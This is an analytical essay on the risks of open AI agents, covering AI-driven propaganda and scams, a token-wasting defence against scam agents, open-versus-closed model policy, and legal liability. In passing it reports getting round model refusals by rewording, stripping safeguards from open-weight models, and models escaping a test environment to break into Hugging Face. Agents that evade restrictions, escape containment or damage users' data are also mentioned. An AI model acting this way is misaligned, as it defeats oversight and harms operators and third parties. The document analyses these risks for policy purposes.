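In these cases, human contacts and established outlets explain an operation's reach better than the number of automated accounts does. The table covers only a handful of operations that AI companies happened to catch, so it would miss a swarm that nobody recognised. Still, anyone who expects agents to transform propaganda has to explain how a thousand new accounts would win an audience when human-run accounts mostly fail to.

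### The 2026 midterm elections

Before the US midterms in November 2026, the New York Times found at least 304 fake pro-Trump accounts on TikTok that used AI-generated influencers. The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms* adds that a Purdue University laboratory found a dozen more on several platforms and an analyst at the security company Alethea found nine on YouTube. An account with an AI-generated influencer is not necessarily run by an agent, since one person with a video generator and a posting schedule could manage dozens.

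Accounts that automatically reply to people also existed before the 2026 campaign. In *Digital Yard Signs*, Linvill and Warren (2024) identified at least 686 accounts on X that used language models to reply to real users' posts about US elections. The two totals come from different platforms and methods, so they don't show whether such accounts became more or less common.

*Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reported in October that Russia had been the most aggressive foreign government online. US officials worried that foreign operators would use AI to plan large campaigns against the vote, as they had elsewhere, but it wasn't clear that they were doing so. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes weakening cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry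 before the election, which may have left fewer people in a position to notice such campaigns.

One incident suggests that a disinformation campaign without followers could reach voters through AI chatbots. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a probably AI-generated video falsely accused the Democratic Senate nominee, James Talarico, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its claims. A voter who would ignore an unknown account might trust the same claim in a chatbot's answer.

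Schroeder and colleagues think some propagandists already target chatbots. The pro-Kremlin Pravda network copies articles across hundreds of web addresses that few people visit, apparently so that AI companies will collect them as training data. Agents would be well suited to filling such sites, because the pages don't need to attract or convince human readers. But the Talarico case doesn't establish that the falsehoods changed any votes. Bode and Groome (2026) write in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, written after the midterms, that fundamental questions remain about AI's effectiveness in elections.

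### ChaosGPT and Moltbook

ChaosGPT, a version of AutoGPT given the goal of destroying humanity, is a useful test of how much a hostile goal matters by itself. In April 2023, its operator ran it in continuous mode. It searched for information about powerful weapons, tried and failed to recruit another AI agent, and posted on Twitter.

The operator's instructions were extremely harmful, but the agent could act on them only through a search engine and a Twitter account. The case offers little reassurance about current agents, because models and tools have improved enormously since then. It does show that an agent's stated goal is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. An agent given a mundane instruction, such as "reply politely to everyone who mentions this candidate", could do more harm if it had a thousand established accounts.

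Large numbers of accounts can be just as misleading. Moltbook, the social network for agents, soon had 1.5 million registered agents, but they belonged to only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each. People had also steered many of the viral posts, including some that readers took as signs that agents were developing their own ideas.

The 1.5 million figure mainly shows how easy it was to register an agent. An owner could register a hundred with a short program and never use most of them. The number of owners is a better guide to how many independent decisions were behind the activity, though it doesn't show who wrote a particular post or how many people read it. The Malaysian platform's thousand accounts similarly belonged to one operation. To judge automated influence, a researcher needs to know how many operators are involved, how much they leave to their agents, and how many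 real people see and pass on the posts. Linvill and Warren partly measured the last of these for Storm-1516.

People could pose as agents on Moltbook, the reverse of the usual worry on X. Observers who trusted the "agent" label overestimated what the agents were doing by themselves.

### Scam conversations

Fraud needs much less reach than propaganda. Suppose the thousand accounts that post 10,000 replies a day get one engagement for every 50 posts, the bottom of the range in the Two Six study. The resulting 200 likes and replies a day would have negligible political influence. But if all 200 came from real people who then talked to the agent, and one in a hundred sent $500, the operator would take in $1,000 a day. The posts would cost $280 even at Fable 5.2's price, and the conversations perhaps another $2 each. With a cheaper model, most of the revenue would be profit.

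Conversation used to be the most labour-intensive part of fraud. Xing, Wang and Yu (2026) explain in *Your Token Is Gone* that romance fraud, fake technical support and investment scams often depended on prepared messages and a lot of manual work. An agent can keep up a persona, translate, answer sceptical questions and change its approach during a long exchange. It can do this with many people at once, and because it remembers details about each one, its attention feels personal.

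Criminals already use AI in fraud of this kind. Anthropic reports a network of fake dating apps designed to defraud their users. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes how North Korean IT workers used AI to expand a scheme for getting jobs under false pretences. AI may write only some of the messages in these schemes, or may help people write them, so neither case shows that an agent can run a whole scam alone.

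Losses are difficult to attribute to agents. Victims know how much money they lost but usually can't tell whether a person, a fixed script or a language model wrote the messages. A single scam may use all three, for example with software making first contact and a person taking over when payment comes up. As with cyberattacks, even a perfect count of scams that used agents would include some that the same criminals would have carried out without them.

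### Wasting a scammer's tokens

Xing and colleagues propose TokenTrap, a defence that uses denial of wallet against scammers. When a defender suspects that an agent is running a scam, TokenTrap sends the agent short, harmless requests that require a lot of computation and reveal nothing about the intended victim. In the main test, the request concerned a difficult mathematical problem about the Riemann zeta function.

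TokenTrap tries to match the request to how the scammer has organised the agents. It asks a single agent to criticise and rewrite its own work. If a supervisor directs several agents, it exploits an auditor that keeps rejecting their answer, and if the agents are equals, it sets them standards they can't all meet. A small language model predicts the arrangement from the conversation. It was correct for 257 of 300 test prompts, but for only 68 of the 100 that described single agents.

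The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, against two baselines. One was a generic request to continue, also repeated for 50 rounds. The other was a single ordinary reply, which used 536 tokens.

| Target | TokenTrap, 50 rounds | Compared with one reply | Generic request, 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.33 million tokens | 2,487 times | 1.31 million tokens |
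| Supervisor and workers | 0.87 million | 1,616 times | 1.30 million |
| Equal agents | 0.30 million | 568 times | 1.32 million |

The large multiples come partly from comparing 50 rounds with one reply. Fifty separate replies of ordinary length would use about 27,000 tokens, and compared with that total, the multiples fall to roughly 50, 32 and 11. The generic request wasted about as many tokens as TokenTrap against a single agent, and considerably more against the two kinds of team. It works by sending an ever longer history back to the model, so a scammer could defeat it by shortening the context. The main advantage of TokenTrap's requests to teams is that they don't depend on a growing history.

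The cost to the scammer may still be small. The most expensive run would cost at least $10.67 at Fable 5.2's full price, but it took the researchers' model 98 minutes on one consumer graphics card. At the card's maximum power of 450 watts, that uses about 0.7 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs perhaps 20 cents. Keeping the card busy could matter more, because it leaves the scammer less time to use the card on real victims.

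The researchers also built the agents they attacked, including the auditor that never accepted an answer. When they replaced the uncompromising standards with cooperative ones and let the agents declare the work finished, token use fell by about 99% and the exchange ended within two rounds. A real scammer would choose the agents' instructions and would have every reason to include a stopping condition.

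TokenTrap also needs its own limits, so that a mistake does not run up an innocent company's bill. In one test, the researchers stopped the trap after 4,000 tokens, five rounds or 60 seconds. Every recorded round with a team of agents used more than 4,000 tokens, so the token limit would end the trap after one round.

Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that TokenTrap reduces the success of real scams. A defender who already suspects a scam is unlikely to lose money, so any benefit would come from leaving the agent less time to deceive other people. A scam operator could avoid losing most of that time by having the agent end any conversation in which the other person starts asking about mathematics.

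## Whether openness itself adds to the danger

A fraudster's agent can run on a closed model such as Claude, whose developer may notice the fraud and close the account. It can also run on an open-weight model on the fraudster's own computer, where no company can see it. This difference is behind the usual argument against open agents:

1. Anyone can change an open agent.
2. Someone who wants to do harm can therefore remove its safeguards.
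3. No provider watches the agent or can withdraw it.
4. Open agents therefore add harm that closed agents would not.

Anyone can change an open harness, whichever model it calls. The rest of the argument depends mostly on the model and where it runs:

| | Closed model | Rented open-weight model | Open-weight model on the operator's hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the operator remove the model's refusals? | No, but rewording a request may get round them | Yes, if the host accepts altered models | Yes |
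| Who else can see the model calls? | The provider | The host | Nobody |
| Who can cut the operator off? | The provider | The host, but the operator can take the model elsewhere | Nobody |

### An open harness with a closed model

OpenClaw's approval prompts are ordinary code, so an operator can switch them off or delete them. The model's refusals are harder to remove because they come from its training, and the parameters stay on the provider's computers. An operator can still try rewording a request, as the people behind the Malaysian propaganda platform did when Claude refused some of theirs.

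The third premise is mostly false in this arrangement. The provider receives the agent's instructions, past actions and tool results with every call. These records are usually much better evidence than a victim has. Anthropic used such records to work out how a Chinese state-linked group had attacked about 30 organisations.

But the provider doesn't see what a script does after the harness starts it, and a criminal's requests can look just like a penetration tester's. Operators can also split their work among providers. The attacker who broke into more than 600 FortiGate devices used several AI services, and MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several providers, so each company may have seen only part of the activity.

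Nobody can recall a harness once its code has been published. ARTEX's developer withdrew its code in October 2026, but 90% of the installations in one count first appeared after that. Each copy still needs a model, and if the only capable models were closed, their providers would have some control over every copy because they can cancel API keys. Withholding the harness would achieve little against skilled attackers, since a competent programmer could write the basic loop in a day.

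### An open-weight model on private hardware

The argument that openness adds to the danger is much stronger when it comes to removing safeguards. According to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China, someone can strip the safeguards from a leading Chinese open-weight model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. A model learns to refuse requests during training, and anyone who has its parameters can train it further on examples in which it complies. Only one person has to pay for this, because they can share the altered model for others to download for free.

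The developer also can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. If researchers find a new way to fool a closed model, its provider can update the model for all customers at once. The developer of an open-weight model can only release a better version, and a criminal has no reason to install one that refuses more often.

Running a large model privately takes expensive hardware, so a small-time scammer may pay a hosting company to run it instead. The host could in principle watch for abuse much as OpenAI does, but a scammer it banned could switch to another host that offers the same model.

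### How often bans stop abuse

There is no good estimate of how often banning an account ends the abuse, because providers can count the accounts they close but rarely learn what the owners do next. The known cases suggest that bans interrupt abuse more reliably than they end it.

Anthropic closed the Chinese state-linked group's accounts after the group had broken into a few of its targets. The person who produced fake news in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts, so losing one would have made little difference. In the attacks of autumn 2026, according to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, criminals used either cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Both are ways round a ban, but using them doesn't show that the attackers had been banned first. They may have picked the open models because they were cheap.

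To find out, providers would have to pool their records and follow known groups across services, for example through shared servers or reused documents. Even then, they might not know whether a group that vanished had given up, bought its own hardware or learned to hide. Bans may also deter some people from trying to misuse a model because they expect its provider to catch them, and a count of closed accounts would not include those people.

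### Marginal risk

Openness did not cause every crime committed with an open model. The argument's conclusion is about marginal risk, which is the harm a technology adds beyond what people could already do without it.

Suppose 1,000 people use agents on closed models for fraud, and the providers ban 600 of them. Without a good open-weight model, 200 of the 600 buy resold access and the rest give up, which leaves 600 active fraudsters, including the 400 who were never banned. With a good open-weight model, 500 of the 600 switch to it and 100 give up, which leaves 900. The open model has added 300 fraudsters. Police counting the fraudsters who use it would find 500, but 200 of those would have carried on anyway.

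The result depends heavily on how well providers monitor their models. If they caught only 100 of the 1,000, and the same proportions switched or gave up, the open model would add 50 fraudsters. If bans rarely work, this is a weaker reason to worry about open models. Defenders of closed models tend to emphasise how much abuse monitoring stops, and if they are right, the marginal risk of open models is larger.

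Marginal risk is an awkward test for a single release. If ten equally good open-weight models are available, each developer can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would make no difference, yet withdrawing all ten would stop the 300 fraudsters. Releasing the first model to reach a new standard has a much bigger effect than releasing the tenth.

The House committees cite a September 2026 finding by an American AI developer that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's American developer had considered it too dangerous for general release. Keeping Mythos Preview closed may therefore have given defenders about five more months. The extra time most helps organisations that install updates quickly.

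The committees describe the break-ins at South Korean banks in September and October as an early warning. According to public reports they cite, the attacker combined an open-source penetration testing tool with a DeepSeek model. Both were open, but that alone doesn't show that openness added to the danger. If the attacker rented the model from DeepSeek or another host, that company could have seen the requests and failed to stop them. The attacker might also have managed with resold access to a closed model. The case is still decent evidence that open tools are good enough for serious crime, which was reasonable to doubt in 2023.

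Openness seems to add little to the risk of accidents. Anthropic's October 2026 report on unintended actions described an agent that got round restrictions under professional supervision, with no open harness or open model involved. Runaway bills also have little to do with openness, since a closed agent can repeat a useless step just as expensively. Running an open-weight model at home even offers some protection, because a loop uses electricity and time but can't produce a bill from a model provider.

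### The case for openness

In July 2026, after a report that some Trump administration officials wanted to limit open models, 25 companies and other groups published a letter called *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation (Ana Maria Constantin, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, 2026). Constantin points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which had not signed, would gain most from a crackdown. Nvidia has a commercial interest in keeping models open because it sells chips to anyone who wants to run one.

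SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026) quotes the letter's main arguments. The signatories write that a "broad community of researchers" can look for weaknesses in open models, and that competition "distributes the benefits of AI broadly across our economy". They also value being able to adapt a model and run it on private infrastructure. They concede that tracking how people use open models is difficult, which can make cybercrime harder to stop.

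The argument about inspection works better for a harness than for a model. A harness is code that a programmer can read, and outsiders have reported hundreds of valid flaws in OpenClaw, including those in the Trail of Bits audit. Openness also let other developers build SeClaw, the variant of OpenClaw on which attacks succeeded considerably less often. A model's parameters are billions of numbers that nobody can read the way a programmer reads code. Researchers can test an open-weight model without permission and study its internal workings, but they may still miss a hidden tendency, and attackers can run the same tests.

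Privacy is harder to weigh because it comes with a loss of oversight. If Marta, the pottery teacher, uses OpenClaw with a closed model, her agent's memory stays on her computer but her pupils' emails still go to the provider. If she runs an open-weight model at home, the emails stay there too. This benefits her, as it would a doctor who handles patients' records. But a fraudster can run a model at home too, and the provider can't detect fraud in messages it never receives.

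The letter's signatories also argue that closed models are not inherently safer. According to 杨's *黄仁勋首推、马斯克转发*, a Chinese news article about the letter, they warn that outsiders can break into or misuse closed models, that these models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that concentrating advanced AI in a few closed models makes these risks worse. A company that can ban criminals from its model can also ban legitimate users, and a fault in a widely used model affects all its customers at once.

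The signatories had an example from days earlier, when the public learned that OpenAI's models had escaped from an offline test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that the models used a previously unknown method of attack and that OpenAI's employees did not notice for several days. Dozens of companies then formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to build open-source tools for defence. OpenAI and Google signed the letter, but Anthropic did not.

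The break-in shows that a closed model can do serious damage even when its own developer runs it. People worried about open models concluded from it that once those models catch up, anyone could have one with the same abilities, and some people would remove its guardrails. Perrigo writes that observers widely consider open models to be three to six months behind the closed ones that carried out the attack. Both conclusions can be right, because we can't tell from the failure of closed models how much worse things would get if everyone had the same model.

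### The House chairmen's report

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published their joint report on Chinese open-weight models. They had spent seven months examining why American companies use these models, including Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, maker of the coding tool Cursor. They conclude that the models are spreading because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones.

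Much of the report concerns China. The chairmen compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was affordable, and Congress later set aside $5 billion to replace it. The chairmen accuse Chinese developers of copying abilities from American models through fake accounts. They also warn that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin, so replacing it later could take months.

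The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American infrastructure, and one assistant there handles about 80,000 conversations a day. Alibaba can't switch off a copy Airbnb already has. But Airbnb may come to depend on new versions, and the chairmen note that some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate licences. The chairmen also argue that the models may behave differently in ways ordinary tests miss. Some of their evidence comes from classified briefings, so outsiders can't check all of it.

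The chairmen don't want to end open-weight AI. Their 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative, along with a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). In its press release *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the House Select Committee on China says the committees also examined whether American companies have an alternative to expensive closed models and cheap Chinese ones. Congress was already considering a bill with similar aims in September. The bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

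This leaves a tension in the report. If Zhipu's model is dangerous because anyone can cheaply remove its safeguards, an equally capable American open-weight model would be dangerous for the same reason. The chairmen could answer that the American model would add little risk, because criminals can already use Zhipu's. That is a fair answer as long as the American model is no better at hacking, but a successful initiative would presumably produce a clearly better open model eventually.

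Early public reaction was limited. Smalley writes that none of the three companies immediately responded to a request for comment. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, supported the report and said that companies would "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost". The July letter contains the most developed case against restricting open models, but it came four months before the report, and its signatories mainly opposed a general ban, which the chairmen do not propose.

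### Whether to build autonomous agents at all

Some researchers object to autonomy whether or not the agent is open. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank AI systems by how much control people give up. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successively higher levels, the model chooses which path the program takes, how it uses a tool, and which steps it takes and when it stops. A fully autonomous agent can also write and run its own code beyond limits that people have set. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, from July 2025, takes a similar position.

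Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risks increase with each level of autonomy. If developers control which code an agent can run, they can block certain actions in advance, such as contacting outsiders, but an agent that writes new code may find a way around this. The researchers found "no clear benefit of fully autonomous AI agents" and many foreseeable harms, and they recommend systems that leave people some control. By their definition, OpenClaw with an unrestricted shell would probably count as fully autonomous, as would a closed agent with the same access.

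All four worked at Hugging Face, which later signed the letter in favour of open weights. The two positions are compatible, because a person can want everyone to be able to inspect and run a model and still want every agent built on it to get permission before it acts.

Others accept that such agents will exist but warn ordinary people not to use them. They include Shadow, the OpenClaw maintainer who gave the January warning about people who can't run a command line, and Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI. Under their advice, an expert could still reasonably experiment on an isolated machine.

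OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, treats the risks mainly as engineering problems. In this view, developers should fix flaws as people report them, and operators should give each agent one trusted user and use separate credentials where the level of trust changes. The project has fixed hundreds of flaws in public, which gives this view some support. The view is less persuasive for prompt injection, which better models and checklists have reduced but not eliminated.

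Part of this disagreement is factual. Mitchell and colleagues rely on human control, and cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems. Those people were trained for the job and knew what was at stake, unlike someone clicking through routine approval prompts. Researchers could measure how well people supervise agents over months of ordinary use, and the results might change minds on either side.

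The finding of no clear benefit is also partly an empirical claim, and it is now dated. Mitchell and colleagues based their analysis on earlier research, product descriptions, industry surveys and news reports from before OpenClaw existed. They did not measure how much time agents save or how often they fail. Many people now find the agents useful enough to accept some risk, although they might get most of the benefit from an agent that asks permission before a few important actions.

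Better measurements wouldn't settle how much protection strangers deserve, or how much privacy or competition to give up for it, because these are questions about values. Suppose everyone agreed that an agent saves its operator five hours a week and causes one serious mistake every two years. Someone who thinks adults should be free to take risks with their own computers would probably allow it. But the mistake may harm someone like Scott Shambaugh, who never agreed to the risk. Steinberger's rule of one trusted user protects the operator but not a stranger whom the agent attacks in an angry blog post.

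### Ease of installation

Shadow's warning suggests another explanation for harm from open agents, that too many inexperienced people run them. Suppose 10,000 experienced operators each have a 1% chance of a serious incident in a year, which would mean about 100 incidents. If an easier installer then attracts 90,000 beginners with a 5% chance each, the total rises to about 4,600, although the licence and the model have not changed.

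Some evidence supports this. Jin and colleagues write that the severity of OpenClaw's risks depends on how people deploy it, for example whether the agent has several users, can be reached by outsiders, uses other people's skills or has access to sensitive accounts. All of these could apply equally to a closed agent. AISLE's finding that outsiders could exploit 93% of exposed installations through their default settings also points towards inexperience, because beginners are the least likely to change the defaults.

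Inexperience can't explain every incident. Summer Yue, whose agent deleted her email, directs alignment research at Meta's AI laboratory, and the Codex user who received an $812 bill is a developer. Inexperience also explains very little about deliberate attacks. The state-linked groups that used ARTEX knew what they were doing, and a safer default would not have slowed them down for long.

Openness and ease of installation are also connected. OpenClaw's licence lets anyone build on it, so companies such as Tencent could offer their own services based on it, which brought in more users. A company with a closed agent can decide to keep beginners out, or change a dangerous default for everyone at once. OpenClaw's developers can change the default in the next version, but the change won't reach computers whose owners never update, and they can't stop someone else from publishing a version without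 the change. Even so, the developers chose to leave the sandbox off in version 2.0, and an open licence didn't require them to.

In March 2026, China's government restricted the use of OpenClaw at state agencies, state-owned companies and banks because of security concerns, while several local governments announced support for businesses built around it. Restricting some users while supporting others makes sense if the danger depends mainly on who runs the agent and what it can access, but it would not stop a criminal who has a private copy.

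If inexperience is the main cause of accidents, incidents per active installation should have risen after August 2026, when version 2.0 made the agent much easier to set up, unless better models made up for it. Operators who changed the code or removed safeguards should also not have many more accidents than equally experienced operators who did neither. To check either prediction, researchers would need to know how many people actively use OpenClaw and how experienced they are, but the published counts of stars and exposed installations don't include this information.

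## Who answers for what an agent does

An agent's attempt to scan the DN42 hobby network left its operator with a $6,531 cloud bill, and the operator asked the network's volunteers for money. Commenters on the programmers' forum Hacker News quoted the operator as arguing that a refund was due because "the mistake was from AI agent not from Human". One commenter wondered whether the operator believed that an agent could bear responsibility, or hadn't understood that the volunteers, Amazon and the company behind the model had nothing to do with each other.

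The operator confuses causing harm, being at fault for it and being legally liable for it. The agent caused the charges by renting servers. Someone is at fault only if they could and should have acted differently, for example by setting a spending limit. Someone is liable if the law makes them pay or accept a punishment. A manufacturer can be liable for a faulty product even if it took every care, and a person can be at fault without owing anyone money.

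An agent can cause a loss but has no money to cover it. If only the agent were responsible, anyone could avoid responsibility by delegating the risky part of a job to an agent.

### The candidates

The operator is usually the obvious person to blame, because they chose the agent's goal, gave it access and decided how closely to watch it. They also benefit from its work and can often prevent an accident with little effort. But operators can't inspect a model or predict how it will interpret a sentence. Even if they follow all the published advice, their agent may still do something bizarre, and blaming them for that comes close to blaming them for using an agent at all.

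Harness developers choose the defaults. If OpenClaw's developers had turned on the sandbox by default in version 2.0, they would have protected everyone who never opens the settings. But developers who give their code away don't know who runs it and can't stop a stranger from deleting the safeguards. If volunteers had to pay for every accident involving their code, many would stop publishing it. Responsibility also depends on what the software is for. ARTEX's developer denied responsibility for other people's crimes, but that denial is less convincing for a tool built to break into computers than it would be for a general assistant.

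The model provider trained the model that selects each action. It also charges for every call and can probably afford to pay compensation. If the model is closed, the provider can monitor its use. However, the provider doesn't decide what the agent can access. A command to delete a folder is routine if the folder holds temporary files but disastrous if it holds the only copy of someone's thesis, and the model may not be able to tell which from its context.

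A skill author who hides a password-stealing script is at fault like any other thief. It is much harder to blame an author whose honest instructions a model misread. OpenClaw agents can also write their own skills, and whoever allowed that is then responsible.

Platforms such as the skill registry ClawHub can protect every future visitor from a malicious skill by removing it. But a registry that had to pay for each malicious skill it missed would probably reject many more honest authors than ClawHub already does. A platform is also more responsible for harm if it encourages the behaviour that causes it. The dating site MoltMatch encouraged agents to create profiles for people, and at least one profile used photos of a Malaysian model without her consent.

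Several of these people can be fully at fault for the same accident. But their payments must add up to the compensation owed, so the law needs rules about who pays.

### Agency, negligence and the courts

In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person and can commit them to a contract. A program is not a legal person, so it can't be an agent in this sense, even if its makers call it one. Courts can instead treat it as its user's tool, which often still binds the user to the contract.

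In 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after its chatbot misinformed him. The airline had suggested, much like the DN42 operator, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?* (Goryachev, 2026) takes the ruling to mean that a company owns everything its AI agent says. That is a broad reading of a small case about an airline's own website. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and an individual running a free program is in a different position.

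Goryachev also describes Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser agent completed purchases without authorisation. In August 2026, courts were still deciding how far such an agent may go before someone else becomes liable. The question is difficult partly because a customer may approve a purchase while the shop objects to an agent making it.

California has ruled out the DN42 operator's argument as a defence. Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of its *Civil Code* has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts calls this ban narrow but targeted. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or show that someone else was partly at fault. The section doesn't exempt open-source developers, but it doesn't by itself make them liable.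 Anyone suing them still needs a valid claim, such as negligence.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes the state's general negligence rule, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill". In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand set out one way to decide what care requires, which is to compare the cost of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Suppose Marta could spend an hour, worth $50, giving her agent a restricted email account to remove a 2% yearly chance of causing $5,000 of damage to other people. The $50 precaution would prevent $100 of expected harm a year, so skipping it would be careless.

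Nobody has good figures for how likely an agent is to cause harm, so a court would more likely ask what a sensible operator would do. Public warnings from OpenClaw's maintainers would be useful evidence of that.

The contract may also limit how much money an operator can recover from a supplier. According to an insurance industry report cited by Goryachev, standard contracts cap damages at 12 months of fees. A customer paying $50 a month could recover at most $600, less than a tenth of the original DN42 bill.

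### Product liability and free software

Product liability lets an injured person claim compensation from a manufacturer without showing that it was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, explicitly includes software. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to bring it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market from that date. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive.

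The new directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied "outside the course ...". According to the directive's recitals (its explanatory introduction), reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* (2024), putting code in an open repository is not in itself commercial, and neither, in principle, is supply by a non-profit organisation. Charging a price is commercial, and so is supplying the software in exchange for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility.

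Liability depends more on the commercial activity around the code than on its licence. The foundation behind OpenClaw would probably be exempt because it gives the program away, although a claimant might point to its funding from OpenAI. A company that builds OpenClaw into a commercial product can be liable for defects in the free code as well as in its own.

The rules for commercial agents are fairly strict. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and a warning can't make a defective product safe. A manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm", and it can't exclude this liability by contract. It may avoid liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, but that would be hard to argue for prompt injection, which researchers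 have documented for years.

If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for a claimant to prove a defect or its link to the damage, the claimant only has to show that it is likely. The court must then presume it unless the manufacturer rebuts it.

The directive's main limitation is the type of damage it covers: death, injury, damage to property that isn't used purely for work, and the loss of data that isn't used for work at all. The table shows how these limits would apply to earlier incidents if a defective commercial product had caused each one in the EU under the new rules.

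| Incident | Main loss | Would the directive cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Codex and DN42 bills | Money | No, because the loss is purely economic |
| Summer Yue's inbox | Deleted emails | Only if she did not use them for work and could not restore them free of charge |
| Jack Luo's dating profile | Privacy | No |
| Blog post about Scott Shambaugh | Reputation | No, unless it caused medically recognised psychological harm |
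| Malicious skills on ClawHub | Stolen passwords | No, though data protection law may apply |

Even without the open-source exemption, the directive would not cover most losses that agents are known to have caused. Victims may still have claims under national law on contracts, negligence or defamation.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act imposes duties before anything goes wrong and leaves compensation to other laws. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the Act's opening articles as amended in July 2026. The Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, involve a practice the Act prohibits, or are covered by its transparency rules in Article 50.

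The Act also exempts people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity. Marta has no duties under it when her agent sorts family email, but she may have some when the agent handles bookings for her classes. Under the Act, such a professional user is a "deployer", while "operator" is a broader term that also covers developers and distributors.

Developers of free harnesses and skills have another exemption. The European Union's *Recital 89* (2024) states that the Act should not require makers of free and open-source tools to meet the duties of companies that build those tools into their own AI systems. *Recital 103* (European Union, 2024) withdraws such exceptions from components that people sell or otherwise make money from, including through paid support. A developer who gives away a harness but charges companies to maintain it could therefore lose the exemption. Open-weight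 models have their own exceptions from some transparency duties, but *Recital 104* (European Union, 2024) excludes models that present a systemic risk.

The EU AI Act does not treat agents as a separate category. The European Commission considers the existing definitions sufficient to cover them, but calls its regulatory thinking on agents "only preliminary". The start date of the rules for many high-risk uses has moved from August 2026 to December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

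Article 50 is therefore the part most likely to affect an ordinary agent now. The law firm Cobalt notes that it has applied since 2 August 2026, although other parts were delayed. It requires providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with AI. Stephenson Harwood, another law firm, reports that the Commission's guidelines list agents among the systems covered. According to Conventus Law, under the draft guidelines, if a provider can't reliably tell whether an agent will interact with a person, the agent must disclose that it is AI wherever an interaction is reasonably foreseeable.

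The DN42 agent's first message, which Lan Tian reproduces, included both the disclosure that Article 50 requires and its user's account name. With the disclosure alone, the volunteers would have known to be careful but not whom to contact.

### Official restrictions and advice

China's March 2026 restrictions on OpenClaw mainly concerned where people could run it. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reported that notices to state bodies and banks warned against installing it on office devices, and that several recipients had to report existing installations for security checks and possible removal. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) reported that some employees could not install it even on personal phones that used their employer's network. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources.

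China's National Vulnerability Database published security guidelines, and the central bank separately warned about AI in finance, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*. Meanwhile, local governments in Shenzhen and Wuxi offered subsidies to companies developing on OpenClaw, according to *China rushes to contain OpenClaw as AI adoption craze collides with security* (2026).

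These notices make an employer responsible for what runs on its network, which is simpler than establishing fault after a leak. They don't help members of the public harmed by someone's private agent. Western companies have also sent mixed signals. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February 2026, and by May the company was internally testing a product based on it.

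British and American agencies have issued advice, such as the FBI's advice to have a person approve payments. This advice isn't binding, but an operator who ignored it would have more trouble persuading a court that they had taken ordinary care.

### Three invented cases

Suppose Marta lets her agent tidy an online folder she shares with her neighbour Ben. She has switched off approval prompts and made no backup, and the agent deletes the only copies of Ben's family photographs. Marta is at fault, since either precaution would have saved them, and Ben could reasonably claim against her for negligence.

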